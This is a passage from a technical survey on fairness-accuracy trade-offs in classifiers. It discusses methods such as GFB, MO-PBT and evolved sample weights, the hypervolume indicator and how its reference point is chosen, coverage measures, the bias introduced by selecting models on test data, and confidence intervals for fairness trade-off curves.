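This is strong evidence for tabular data and equalised odds. However, Cruz and Hardt ran no experiments on images or text, and they did not include the preference-conditioned networks of the previous section. A plot of accuracy against the gap also doesn't show the drawback of needing race at decision time. Still, anyone who proposes a new joint method for tabular data should at least show that it beats a threshold sweep on a well-tuned boosted model.

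### Training features for later thresholding

Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB) combines the two approaches (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026, *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*). It trains the network so that the later threshold search can reach better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy, then runs the same binary search as FairBayes.

Sakata and Fukuchi start from the model with no gap. As the limit on the gap loosens, the thresholds move back towards 0.5, and some people get the more accurate decision again. Each of these people adds |2η − 1| to the expected number of correct decisions. Sakata and Fukuchi conclude that the network should place them close to the zero-gap threshold, so that even a slight loosening recovers much of the lost accuracy.

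GFB splits the network into a feature extractor and a prediction head. The head learns to minimise the prediction loss. The extractor minimises

(1 − λ) × distance + λ × prediction loss

The distance term covers only people whose scores lie between the ordinary threshold and their group's zero-gap threshold, and measures how far each score is from the zero-gap threshold. If t = 0.1 closed the gap in the earlier example, the zero-gap thresholds on the score z would be about 0.30 for the larger group and −0.63 for the smaller group. The loss would then pull scores between 0 and 0.30 in the larger group towards 0.30, and scores between −0.63 and 0 in the smaller group towards −0.63.

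The zero-gap threshold moves whenever the scores do, so GFB recomputes it on each mini-batch. It uses a smooth version φ of the gap, and differentiates the condition φ(z, t) = 0 to find how t responds to each score:

∂t/∂z = −(∂φ/∂z)/(∂φ/∂t)

The theory is weaker than it looks because it covers only the accuracy regained by loosening the limit on the gap. Moving someone's probability further from 0.5 also makes the zero-gap decision about them more likely to be wrong, which lowers accuracy at zero gap. Changing the features cannot beat the exact thresholds on the true probabilities, since a classifier on transformed features is still a classifier on the original ones. Any advantage over FairBayes must therefore come from the imperfect probabilities that a network learns from limited data.

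GFB seems to have some advantage over FairBayes. Its average hypervolume was higher on CelebA, UTKFace, Adult and COMPAS, although its plotted curve was not clearly better on Adult. Training took 1.2 to 1.7 times as long. On CelebA it took about 50 minutes instead of 30, after which changing the limit took about 0.05 seconds. Sakata and Fukuchi restrict the method to two groups and two classes, and it does not yet handle equalised odds.

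### Searching over hyperparameters

A developer can also get a set of models by varying ordinary settings such as depth, learning rate and regularisation. Cruz and Hardt note that doing so can produce a wide range of fairness gaps from the same algorithm. Multi-objective hyperparameter search trains many configurations and keeps those that no other configuration dominates. Because the search only measures the gap, it needs no smooth surrogate and works even with models that have no gradients.

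Searching configurations takes many training runs. MO-ASHA, a multi-objective form of successive halving, reduces the training needed by stopping weak configurations early. Suppose it starts 90 configurations for one epoch each, continues the best 30 to three epochs, and continues the best ten of those to nine. That takes 210 epochs, whereas training all 90 to the end would take 810. MO-ASHA ranks configurations by dominance, so the ones it continues can have different balances of error and gap. As in an archive of models from one run, half-trained networks that act as constant classifiers survive this ranking unless the developer removes them.

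MO-PBT, a multi-objective form of population-based training, trains a group of networks in parallel. At intervals, the algorithm replaces the weights and settings of poorly ranked networks with those of well-ranked ones, then perturbs the copied settings. A setting such as the weight on a fairness loss can therefore change during a run. Dushatskiy and colleagues introduced MO-PBT in 2023 and found that it beat both random search and MO-ASHA on problems that included trading accuracy against fairness. MO-PBT and MO-ASHA can tune a jointly trained network as easily as an ordinary one, so they can be used with joint training or instead of it.

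### Evolving forests and sample weights

Evolutionary methods keep a population of candidates and create new ones from the best. Two recent methods use NSGA-II, which ranks candidates by dominance and, among those of equal rank, selects first those in sparse regions of the front. It then combines the settings of pairs of good candidates and changes a few settings at random.

*FairRF* searches over random forest configurations. Each candidate sets the number of trees, four other hyperparameters, and the percentage of the training data, from 10% to 100%, in which the recorded sensitive attribute is flipped. Flipping 50% turns the attribute into noise, while flipping 100% trains the forest with the groups swapped, although the test data keeps the true values. The search optimises accuracy and the demographic parity gap with a population of 50 over 25 generations, and takes about ten minutes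 on a 32-processor machine.

The table compares the average model in the returned set with a single forest tuned by grid search and with random search over the same recipes.

| Data and attribute | FairRF: accuracy | FairRF: gap | Tuned forest: accuracy | Tuned forest: gap | Random search: accuracy | Random search: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.856 | 0.164 | 0.841 | 0.191 | 0.842 | 0.180 |
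| COMPAS, sex | 0.668 | 0.088 | 0.649 | 0.170 | 0.658 | 0.124 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.671 | 0.150 | 0.649 | 0.150 | 0.653 | 0.152 |

FairRF substantially reduced the gap on COMPAS with sex as the attribute, but the accuracy figures are suspicious. A forest tuned over the same hyperparameters should be at least about as accurate as the average member of a set also optimized for fairness, yet it is 1.5 to 2.2 points less accurate. Either the baseline was badly tuned or the search had an unfair advantage. *FairRF* describes the scores that guide the search as validation scores in one place and test scores in another. Using test scores would explain the difference.

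Simpler methods also did well against it. Logistic regression with reweighted training data produced the most non-dominated results when fairness was measured by the demographic parity gap. A random forest with Hardt and colleagues' correction produced the most when fairness was measured by the average of the differences in true and false positive rates.

The reweighting gives each person the weight P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label), which makes group and label independent in the weighted data. A model trained with weight w₁ on a group's positives and w₀ on its negatives approves when w₁η > w₀(1 − η), or η > w₀/(w₀ + w₁). For the lender this gives:

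| Group | Weight if repaid | Weight if defaulted | Equivalent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.571 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.400 |

These are the equal opportunity thresholds for t = 0.1. With two groups, the formula always gives the best equal opportunity thresholds for some t, provided the model is flexible enough to learn the probabilities. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) uses the same connection to aim for the optimal fair classifier, either by resampling the data or by setting different misclassification costs for each group.

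*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) uses NSGA-II to set the weights instead. Each candidate has one weight between 0 and 2 for every combination of group and label, so a dataset with one binary attribute needs four. Each run evolves a population of 20 for 50 generations, and each of the 1,000 evaluations uses tenfold cross-validation. The paper compares the evolved weights with the fixed formula and with equal weights on 11 datasets with 20 train-test splits, running each of these two baselines with 1,000 random seeds.

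Evolved weights gave a significantly larger hypervolume than both alternatives on 10 of the 11 datasets when the objectives were accuracy and demographic parity. They did so on only two datasets when the fairness measure was the largest deviation in a group's false negative rate, scaled by how common positives are in that group. Saini and colleagues suggest that demographic parity is easier to improve because a model can narrow the gap in approval rates by approving fewer people in every group.

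Much of the advantage comes from how the comparison was designed. The fixed formula corresponds to one pair of thresholds, so 1,000 seeds give 1,000 versions of nearly the same model, while evolution can use a different pair each time. The experiments did not include the natural baseline, a single forest with its group thresholds varied across their full range. For a flexible model, this baseline covers nearly the same set of classifiers with one training run.

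## Measuring a set of models: hypervolume and coverage

Two sets of models are harder to compare than two models. One set may reach lower errors while the other reaches smaller gaps between groups, or their curves may cross several times. Researchers usually reduce each set to its hypervolume, the area (or volume, with more than two objectives) that the set dominates, bounded by a deliberately bad reference point.

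Suppose a training method gives the lender three models with these errors and demographic parity gaps:

J1 = (0.15, 0.20), J2 = (0.17, 0.08), J3 = (0.24, 0.01)

Take (0.30, 0.25) as the reference point. On a plot with error on the horizontal axis and the gap on the vertical axis, each model dominates a rectangle that stretches up and to the right as far as the reference point. The hypervolume is the area of the three rectangles together, with overlaps counted once. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, define it for any number of objectives as

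H(S) = Λ({q : p ≤ q ≤ r for some p in S})

where S is the set of models, r is the reference point, Λ measures area or volume, and ≤ has to hold on every objective.

With two objectives the calculation is short:

1. Drop every model that is worse than the reference point on either objective, then drop the dominated models.
2. Sort the rest by error, lowest first.
3. For each model, multiply the distance to the next model's error by the distance from its own gap to the reference gap. For the last model, use the reference error as the next error.
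4. Add the products.

| Model | Width | Height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | 0.17 − 0.15 = 0.02 | 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 | 0.0010 |
| J2 | 0.24 − 0.17 = 0.07 | 0.25 − 0.08 = 0.17 | 0.0119 |
| J3 | 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06 | 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24 | 0.0144 |
| Total | | | 0.0273 |

A model's contribution is the area the set loses without it, which is usually smaller than its strip in the table. If the lender deletes J2, J1's strip widens to 0.09 and the total becomes 0.09 × 0.05 + 0.0144 = 0.0189. The hypervolume falls by 0.0084, or 31%.

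With a reference point of (2, 2), the hypervolume of all three models is 3.67. Deleting J2 still lowers it by 0.0084, because J2's contribution is the rectangle between it and its two neighbours (0.07 × 0.12), wherever the reference point lies. But 0.0084 is now only 0.2% of the total. Nearly all of the 3.67 is area that any reasonable set would dominate, so a distant reference point makes important differences look small. In a table rounded to two decimals, losing J2, the lender's best compromise, would only change the hypervolume from 3.67 to 3.66.

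### What a higher hypervolume means

Hypervolume is consistent with dominance between sets of models. If set B has, for every model in set A, a model at least as good on both objectives, and the reverse is false, then B has a strictly larger hypervolume, as long as the reference point is worse than all the models. Guerreiro and colleagues note that only measures based on hypervolume are known to have this property.

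The converse is false. A larger hypervolume rules out only that the other set is better in this sense. Suppose a competing method gives

K1 = (0.16, 0.12), K2 = (0.19, 0.03), K3 = (0.25, 0.02)

J3 dominates K3, and no other model in either set dominates one in the other. With the reference point at (0.30, 0.25), K has a hypervolume of 0.0286 and beats J. At (1, 1) the order reverses, with 0.833 for J and 0.820 for K. For any reference point worse than all six models, the difference is

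H(J) − H(K) = 0.01 × (r₁ + r₂) − 0.0068

so J wins whenever the two coordinates add up to more than 0.68. J has the most accurate model and the one with the smallest gap, while K is stronger in between, and moving the reference point away gives more weight to the ends. When two fronts cross, the ranking can therefore depend on a choice that has nothing to do with either method.

Hypervolume also combines closeness to the true front and spread in one number. A single model at (0.16, 0.05) would have a hypervolume of 0.0280, more than all three J models together. That model might be the best one to deploy, but a regulator who wanted a gap of 0.01 could not get it from a set containing only that model.

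Hypervolume also depends on how the models are spaced along the front. On a straight front, even spacing gives the largest hypervolume, but on a curved one the best spacing depends on the slope. Each model adds a rectangle between its neighbours, so models on a nearly flat or nearly vertical stretch add little even when they are far apart.

Hypervolume has one practical advantage over distance-based measures, which is that rescaling an objective doesn't change how it ranks the sets. Multiplying an objective and its reference-point value by ten multiplies every set's hypervolume by ten. Nobody has to decide how many points of error are comparable to a point of gap before computing it, although choosing the reference point involves a similar decision.

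### Choosing the reference point

Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues (2018), in *How to Specify a Reference Point in Hypervolume Calculation*, found that studies of the same test problem had placed the reference point at the worst values on the front, or 1%, 10%, 40% or 100% beyond them. The table shows several such rules applied to J.

| Rule | Reference point | Hypervolume | Lost without J1 | Lost without J2 | Lost without J3 |
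|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst values in the set | (0.240, 0.200) | 0.0084 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Worst values plus 10% of the range | (0.249, 0.219) | 0.0120 | 3% | 70% | 5% |
| Worst values plus one grid step | (0.285, 0.295) | 0.0298 | 6% | 28% | 11% |
| Fixed at (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.833 | 2% | 1% | 6% |
| Fixed at (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 3.673 | 1% | 0.2% | 3% |

If the reference point is set at the worst values, the two end models add nothing to the hypervolume, so most researchers add a margin. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (2023), which introduced MO-PBT, takes the worst value of each objective over the fronts of all the methods and adds 10% of the range. This keeps every model inside the box without moving the reference point far away. *Multi-Objective Hierarchical Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) pools every proposal from every run and adds 1%.

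Under these rules the reference point depends on which methods are compared. With only J and K, the 10% rule puts it at (0.260, 0.219), and K has the larger hypervolume, 0.0163 to 0.0143. Adding a much worse third method, whose only model has an error of 0.50 and a gap of 0.50, moves the reference point to (0.535, 0.549). J then has the larger hypervolume, 0.199 to 0.195. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) warns that the usual rules remain unreliable when the methods differ greatly in quality, and bases the reference point on random sampling instead.

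Ishibuchi and colleagues derive the margin from the number of models. They first rescale both objectives so that the best value on the front is 0 and the worst is 1. For μ models, each coordinate of the reference point is then

r = 1 + 1/(μ − 1)

which is one grid step beyond the worst value if the models are evenly spaced. On a straight front, this choice gives every evenly spaced model the same contribution. With a closer reference point the end models count for less than the others, and with a more distant one they count for more. For three models the margin is 50% of the range, for eleven it is 10%, and for fifty about 2%. J doesn't lie on a straight line, so its models still contribute unequally under this rule. The rule also assumes that competing sets are the same size. If a sweep of 100 preference vectors leaves 40 non-dominated models and another method returns five, someone has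 to decide which μ to use.

A fixed reference point avoids both problems, and later researchers can reuse it. Saini and colleagues put it at an error of 1 and a gap of 1, and *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (2024) uses zero accuracy, in both cases because nothing can be worse. These limits are much too far away for fairness work. The best constant prediction on Adult has an error of about 0.25 and no gap, so it alone scores 0.75 with (1, 1) as the reference point. The ordinary network that Han and colleagues trained, with an error of 0.147 and a gap of 0.167, would score only 0.71. The hypervolumes that Saini and colleagues measured cluster so close to 1 that they chose a statistical model designed for such data.

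A better fixed reference value for error is the error of the best constant prediction. A constant classifier, or any less accurate model, then adds no area. For the fairness gap, a natural choice is a value slightly larger than the gap of a model trained only for accuracy. Both values are available before anyone trains a fairness method, so nobody can adjust the reference point to suit a result.

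Du and colleagues chose the reference point (2, 1) to favour their fairness loss, which they regard as the harder one to optimise. This works only if the 2 is the error coordinate. For a single model with error e and gap g, the hypervolume is (r_e − e)(r_g − g), so each unit of reduction in the gap adds r_e − e to the hypervolume. A larger r_e therefore gives more weight to fairness. In the J example, with error at 2 and the gap at 1, the fairest model contributes 7% of the total and the most accurate one 1%. With the coordinates swapped, the figures are 3% and 2%. Du and colleagues write their other vectors with fairness first, and if they did so here too, their reference point favours accuracy.

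### Relative hypervolume

A hypervolume of 0.0273 is hard to interpret without its reference point and scale. Relative hypervolume divides it by the largest value that a set could plausibly reach. *Preference-Driven Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization with Conditional Computation* (2025) divides by the volume of the box between the reference point and an ideal point that all methods share. For J, the ideal point is (0.15, 0.01) and the reference point is (0.30, 0.25), so the box has an area of 0.036 and the relative hypervolume is 0.76. With an ideal point of (0, 0), the same set would score 0.36.

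A set's hypervolume can also be divided by that of the best front found so far. Pooling J and K leaves five non-dominated models with a hypervolume of 0.0306, so J scores 0.89 and K scores 0.93. A score of 1 on this scale means only that a set matches the best front found so far, which may still be far from the true front.

Dividing by the pooled hypervolume still leaves scores close together when the reference point is distant. At (2, 2), J's share is 0.999 and K's is 0.990. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* subtracts instead and reports log₁₀(H\* − H), where H\* is the best-known hypervolume and lower scores are better. The subtraction removes most of the area that every set dominates, and the logarithm makes small remaining differences visible. At the reference point (0.30, 0.25), J scores −2.5 and K scores −2.7. The measure can also exaggerate trivial differences, since halving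 a negligible shortfall changes the score as much as halving a large one.

### Measures of coverage

Hypervolume does not show how many models a set has or where the gaps between them are. The table gives six other measures for J, for K, and for J after the lender deletes its best compromise, J2. The five pooled models serve as the known front for measures that need one.

| Measure | Better | J | K | J without J2 |
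|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of non-dominated models | higher | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Spacing | lower | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| Range | higher | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Inverted generational distance | lower | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.047 |
| Two-set coverage of the other method | higher | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Inverted hypervolume | lower | 0.0087 | 0.0074 | 0.0171 |

The number of non-dominated models depends heavily on how many models the developer evaluates. A network that takes a preference vector as input can produce 200 models as easily as 20, and most of the extra ones may be nearly identical. In *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs*, Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2025) also divide this number by the total number of models in the set. The ratio corrects for how many models were evaluated, but a method that returns a single model always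 gets a perfect score.

Spacing measures how evenly a set of models is spread. It is the standard deviation of the distances from each model to its nearest neighbour, where distance here is the difference in error plus the difference in gap. J1 is 0.14 from J2, and J2 is 0.14 from J3, so J's spacing is zero, the best possible score. Any set of two models also has zero spacing, so deleting J2 leaves the score unchanged. Two tight clusters at opposite ends of the front can also score zero, because each model's nearest neighbour is in its own cluster. Spacing also depends on the scales and the type of distance. With straight-line distances, J's spacing is 0.013.

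Özbulak and colleagues measure evenness with a uniformity score, 1/(1 + D), where D is the standard deviation of the number of neighbours that each model has within a chosen radius. For J, the score is 0.63 with a radius of 0.13, but 1 with a radius of 0.05 (no model has a neighbour) or 0.25 (every model has two). The formula gives a more even set a higher score, but they treat lower scores as better and report one minus the score. Anyone who reuses the measure should therefore first check whether higher or lower values mean a more even set.

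The range is calculated by dividing the set's span in each objective by the known front's span and multiplying the results. K covers the full span of errors but only 0.10 of the 0.19 span in gaps, which gives 0.53. The range depends only on the extreme values of each objective and is easy to inflate. If K also contained a useless constant classifier with an error of 0.40 and no gap, that classifier would extend the known front. The ranges would then be 0.58 for K and 0.34 for J, putting K well ahead of J instead of well behind.

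Inverted generational distance is the average distance from each point on the known front to the nearest model in the set. Losing J2 does worsen the score, because the middle of the front is then far from any model. The weakness of this measure is that researchers usually have to assemble the known front from the competing methods' own results, so a method that supplies many of the front's points gets many zero distances. If a new method's models dominated that whole front, they would score worse than the old front itself, which scores zero. Ishibuchi and colleagues add that with many objectives, the set with the best score can be much less spread out than the front.

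Two-set coverage measures dominance, not spread, despite its name. C(J, K) is the share of models in K that some model in J equals or dominates. Here C(J, K) is 1/3 and C(K, J) is zero, so both directions need reporting. The measure ignores how much better one model is than another, and a set can score better after losing a model. Without K3, both values would be zero and K would seem to have caught up with J, although K's hypervolume would have fallen from 0.0286 to 0.0281.

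Inverted hypervolume has a less settled meaning. One definition is the part of the box between the ideal and reference points that a set fails to dominate, which for J is 0.0360 − 0.0273 = 0.0087. With a fixed box, this measure ranks sets exactly as hypervolume does, so reporting both adds no evidence.

Combining the measures into one score creates new problems. Özbulak and colleagues plot five of them on a radar chart and rank systems by the enclosed area. They tested this on two versions of a Pareto HyperNetwork that detected glaucoma from 3,300 retinal images. The objectives were accuracy and the equalised odds gaps for race and gender.

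| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Non-dominated models, relative to the larger set | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Share of models that are non-dominated | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Uniformity | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Range | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Radar area | 0.30 | 0.37 |

They conclude that System 2 is better suited to tuning the trade-off, although System 1 has the larger hypervolume, the measure they call more reliable. Two of the five spokes count non-dominated models, so these counts get double weight. The area also depends on the order of the spokes, because it sums the products of adjacent values. With the order hypervolume, uniformity, share, range and number, System 1's area rises from 0.30 to 0.37 without any change in its results, though System 2 stays ahead at 0.40. It is safer to report hypervolume with one measure of spread, and to plot the models whenever there are only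 two objectives.

### Training on hypervolume

Since hypervolume is the usual score, a developer may want to train on it directly, which requires knowing how it changes when one model moves. If J2's error falls by a small amount δ, its rectangle grows to the left along the exposed edge between its own gap and J1's. This edge has length 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12, so the hypervolume grows by 0.12δ. If J2's gap falls by δ instead, the rectangle grows downwards along an edge of length 0.24 − 0.17 = 0.07. These two lengths are the sizes of the gradient's components for error and gap, and they can serve as weights on the model's two losses.

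| Model | Edge for error | Edge for gap | Share of weight on error | Share with reference point (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 71% | 99% |
| J2 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 63% | 63% |
| J3 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 54% | 4% |

The developer never chooses a preference vector, because each model's loss weights depend on its neighbours' positions and change as the models move. The reference point affects only the models at the two ends of the front. With a distant reference point, J1 is trained almost purely for accuracy and J3 almost purely for fairness, which widens the front but can also push J3 towards a constant classifier.

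Deist, Grewal and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective Learning to Predict Pareto Fronts Using Hypervolume Maximization*, turn this into a method that trains several networks together. For a batch of data, it works as follows:

1. Compute every network's losses.
2. Sort the networks into ranked fronts: the non-dominated ones, then those that become non-dominated once the first front is removed, and so on.
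3. Within each front, compute the edge lengths for every network and rescale them so that the vector of weights has length one. For J2, (0.12, 0.07) becomes (0.86, 0.50).
4. Update each network to lower its weighted sum of losses.

The ranking is necessary because a strictly dominated network has no exposed edges. Moving it slightly doesn't change the hypervolume, so its gradient is zero and it would never improve. When the method maximises the hypervolume of each front separately, the dominated networks keep moving and eventually join the leading front. The rescaling keeps a network from stalling when its neighbours are close and both its edges are short.

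Deist and colleagues prefer to compute the weights separately for every training example, so that the networks' outputs cover the trade-offs for each one. In their tests on three problems, the outputs were well spread, and the advantage over other methods was clearest on asymmetric fronts. This version does not work for group fairness, because a single applicant has no demographic parity gap. Group fairness requires the paper's simpler version, which averages losses over a batch and computes one set of weights per network. That version is faster, but noise in the batch gap can reorder the networks, and so change their weights, between steps. The number of networks is also fixed in advance, and memory use grows with it.

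A hypernetwork avoids that limit. *Improving Pareto Front Learning via Multi-Sample Hypernetworks* (2022) introduces PHN-HVI, which generates models for several preference vectors at once and trains the hypernetwork to increase their joint hypervolume. The paper reports that PHN-HVI achieved higher hypervolume than PHN-LS, PHN-EPO and COSMOS, but none of those three methods optimises hypervolume. The experiments also used validation hypervolume to select the final models. A second measure, such as inverted generational distance, would show whether the models are better or only score better on hypervolume. Hypervolume also stays the same if two preference vectors swap models, so by itself it does not ensure that a request for more fairness yields a fairer model.

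Hypervolume can also guide the choice of preference vectors while the losses keep their ordinary weights. Celik and colleagues describe an earlier bilevel method that does this by adjusting a finite set of preferences to improve the hypervolume of the resulting models. Like Deist and colleagues' method, it returns a fixed number of models.

All these methods compute hypervolume on surrogate losses during training, which may not match the thresholded error and gap.

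### More than two objectives

A lender that wants accuracy and small gaps for both sex and race has three objectives. The sweep still works here. It sorts the models by the third objective, cuts the volume into slices at each model's value, computes each slice's area with the two-objective method, multiplies that area by the slice's thickness, and adds up the results. Each further objective typically multiplies the running time of this kind of algorithm by the number of models. Guerreiro and colleagues report that exact computation is #P-hard when the number of objectives is unrestricted, so no algorithm is likely to stay fast as the number of objectives grows.

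Computing hypervolume exactly takes little time for three objectives and a few hundred models, because some algorithms have running times that grow only slightly faster than the number of models. Running time becomes a problem when a developer treats every intersection of race, sex and age as a separate objective, or recomputes hypervolume at every training step. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) points to estimation by random sampling as the alternative. This method draws random points in the box between the ideal and reference points and calculates the share that the set dominates. With 10,000 points and a true share of 0.76, the standard error is about 0.004.

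The reference point also needs more care. Ishibuchi and colleagues searched for the best set of 50 models on a three-objective test problem whose front is an inverted triangle. All 50 lay inside the triangle when the reference point was at the worst values, but 49 lay on its sides when the reference point was ten times as far out. For three objectives, their rule replaces μ − 1 with the number of steps along each side of an evenly spaced triangular grid. With 25 models, the largest such grid has 21 points and five steps per side, so r = 1 + 1/5 = 1.2.

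Hypervolume can also help shorten a long list of models for the people who have to choose one. A greedy method starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the model that increases the hypervolume most, until the list has, say, five models. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a guarantee that this list has at least 63% of the hypervolume of the best possible list of the same length. They also recommend computing each model's contribution from differences between coordinates, because subtracting one large hypervolume from another loses precision, especially when the reference point is distant.

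## Comparing optimisers and choosing a model on held-out data

Researchers compute hypervolume from measured errors and gaps, and a gap measured on a finite test set is noisy. If a model approves shares p_A and p_B of the n_A and n_B test cases in the two groups, the standard error of its demographic parity gap is

√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B)

For the lender's original model, which approves 70% of 600 people in group A and 45% of 400 in group B, this comes to about 0.03. On such a test set, one method's front could easily lie 0.03 below another's even if the two methods were equally good. A fair comparison treats the methods alike and gives the noise as little influence as possible:

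1. Split the data into training, validation and test sets, and use the same splits for every method.
2. Give every method the same tuning budget, say 20 configurations, and choose among them by the same validation score.
3. Produce the same number of candidate models with each method, say 25.
4. Remove the dominated models on the validation data, then freeze the list.
5. Measure the frozen list once on the test data and compute its hypervolume.
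6. Repeat with several random seeds and several splits, and report the difference between the methods on each split.

A threshold sweep produces 25 candidates in seconds, while producing 25 separate networks takes 25 training runs. This difference belongs in the results as training time. Comparing 200 candidates from the faster method with 25 from the slower one would still be unfair, because the best of 200 noisy measurements tends to look better than the best of 25 by luck alone.

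New seeds on a single split show only how much training varies, because the test cases stay the same. New splits also vary the test cases, but the test sets overlap, so the results are not fully independent. The usual five repetitions are few, since one of two equally good methods would beat the other on all five in about one of every 16 comparisons.

### Selecting on the test set

Suppose a developer trains the same model 20 times and measures each copy on a different test split. Every copy has a true gap of 0.10, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.03. The smallest of the 20 measurements will be, on average, 1.87 standard deviations below the true gap, or about 0.10 − 1.87 × 0.03 = 0.044. A developer who reports that copy will seem to have cut the gap by more than half.

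| Copies | Average smallest gap | Average number of non-dominated copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.065 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.054 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 0.044 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 5.2 |

The last column gives the expected number of surviving copies, which is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n if the noise in the error is independent of the noise in the gap. A plot of the three or four surviving copies would look like a short trade-off curve, even though they are all the same model.

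The bias is smaller when all the copies share one test set, because they make the same decision about most people and so share most of the noise. If only 0.015 of the noise is specific to each copy, the best of 20 will have a measured gap of about 0.072.

Wei and Niethammer's pooled front comes close to the bad case, because they measured each network on its own test half and used the same measurements to discard the dominated ones. Celik and colleagues remove dominated models by test error and count the rest as Pareto-optimal solutions. In their multi-task experiments, they also pick the model closest to the ideal point on the test front and report its test accuracy. This let MOSEL pick from a whole front, while most of the competing methods had a single model.

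Computing hypervolume has the same effect as removing dominated models by hand, because dominated points add no area. The test hypervolumes of Ruchte and Grabocka and of Sakata and Fukuchi therefore include some of this bias too. The bias matters most when the test set is small or one method has noisier candidates than another.

Filtering on validation data reduces the bias without removing it. If four of the 20 copies pass the filter, the smallest of their four test gaps still averages 0.069. A cleaner method is to fix several limits on the gap in advance, use the validation data to choose the most accurate model that meets each limit, and report its test error and gap whatever they turn out to be. In the example, the reported gap would then average 0.10. Cruz and Hardt, like Padh and colleagues, chose their models on validation data.

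### Confidence intervals for the trade-off curve

Taufiq and colleagues use held-out data to put an interval around τ\*(ψ), the smallest gap that any model in a given class can have with an accuracy of at least ψ. They begin with intervals for a single model. Hoeffding's inequality gives one that holds for any sample size. With probability at least 1 − α, a rate measured on n independent cases is within

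δ = √(ln(2/α)/(2n))

of the true rate. At 95% confidence, an accuracy measured on 1,234 cases, a fifth of the cleaned COMPAS data, has a margin of 0.039. A true positive rate measured on 100 people has a margin of 0.136.

Taufiq and colleagues describe two ways to bound a gap, which is the difference between two groups' rates. The first bounds each group's rate separately and adds the margins. The second pairs each member of the smaller group with a random member of the larger one and bounds the average difference within pairs. With 100 people in each group, pairing gives a margin of 0.27 and separate bounds give 0.30. With 100 people in one group and 1,000 in the other, pairing still gives 0.27 because it discards 900 people, while separate bounds give 0.20. Pairing is therefore worth using only when the groups are of similar size.

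Hoeffding's margins are wide because they allow for the worst case. For an accuracy of 0.66 on 1,234 cases, the ordinary normal approximation gives a margin of 0.026 instead of 0.039. Taufiq and colleagues also compute intervals from Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance, and from the bootstrap, which resamples the test cases. They found all three kinds of interval informative with as few as 500 cases on COMPAS and 1,000 on the other datasets.

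The upper bound on the curve follows from a simple argument. Suppose a model's true accuracy is at least L with probability 1 − α/2, and its true gap is at most U with the same probability. Both statements hold together with probability at least 1 − α. The model itself then proves that an accuracy of L and a gap of U are attainable, so

τ\*(L) ≤ U

This holds however badly the model was trained, although a bad model gives a loose bound.

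The lender's model M2 had an error of 0.23 and a gap of 0.12 on 1,000 borrowers. Hoeffding's inequality gives L = 0.727 and U = 0.265, so the lender can be 95% confident only that some model with an accuracy of at least 0.727 has a gap of at most 0.265. This is nearly useless, since M1 already has an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.25. The normal approximation gives tighter bounds of L = 0.744 and U = 0.19.

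A lower bound is harder, because one model's gap does not show how small another model's gap could be. If the model's true accuracy is at most U′ and its true gap is at least L′, again each with probability 1 − α/2, Taufiq and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − α

τ\*(U′) ≥ L′ − Δ

where Δ is the model's gap minus the best attainable gap at the same accuracy. Nobody knows Δ. They estimate it by training a few ordinary networks at fixed penalty weights and recording the largest amount by which any of them beats the YOTO curve. For M2, the normal approximation gives U′ = 0.796 and L′ = 0.05. If a separately trained network had a gap 0.03 smaller at the same accuracy, the lower bound at 0.796 would be only 0.02.

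This estimate of Δ is too small whenever the extra networks are far from the best, and a bound that uses it can then exclude attainable models. A theorem in the paper shows that Δ shrinks towards zero as the training data grow, but it assumes that training finds the smallest gap on the training data at the required accuracy, which gradient descent on a surrogate loss does not ensure. The lower bound therefore depends partly on a judgement about how well the networks were trained, whereas the upper bound is guaranteed.

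Taufiq and colleagues got their two COMPAS curves from one YOTO model after splitting 2,000 held-out defendants at random. One curve looked worse at accuracies from 0.62 to 0.66. If each part had 1,000 defendants, Hoeffding's margin for accuracy alone is 0.043, as wide as that whole range. Both curves fell inside the interval, so the method correctly did not favour either. They stopped training a second network of the same design after 20 epochs. Its curve lay above the interval, and the method flagged it as worse than attainable.

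They then applied the test to other training methods on four datasets and three fairness criteria. It flagged 45% of the models from adversarial training, 35% of those from a post-processing method and 2% of separately trained networks. These figures treat each model's own error and gap as exact. When Taufiq and colleagues allowed for that noise too, the shares fell to 20%, 23% and 2%. They describe the results as similar, but more than half of the apparent failures of adversarial training disappeared. (None of the YOTO models failed, which is no evidence in their favour, because the interval is built around them.)

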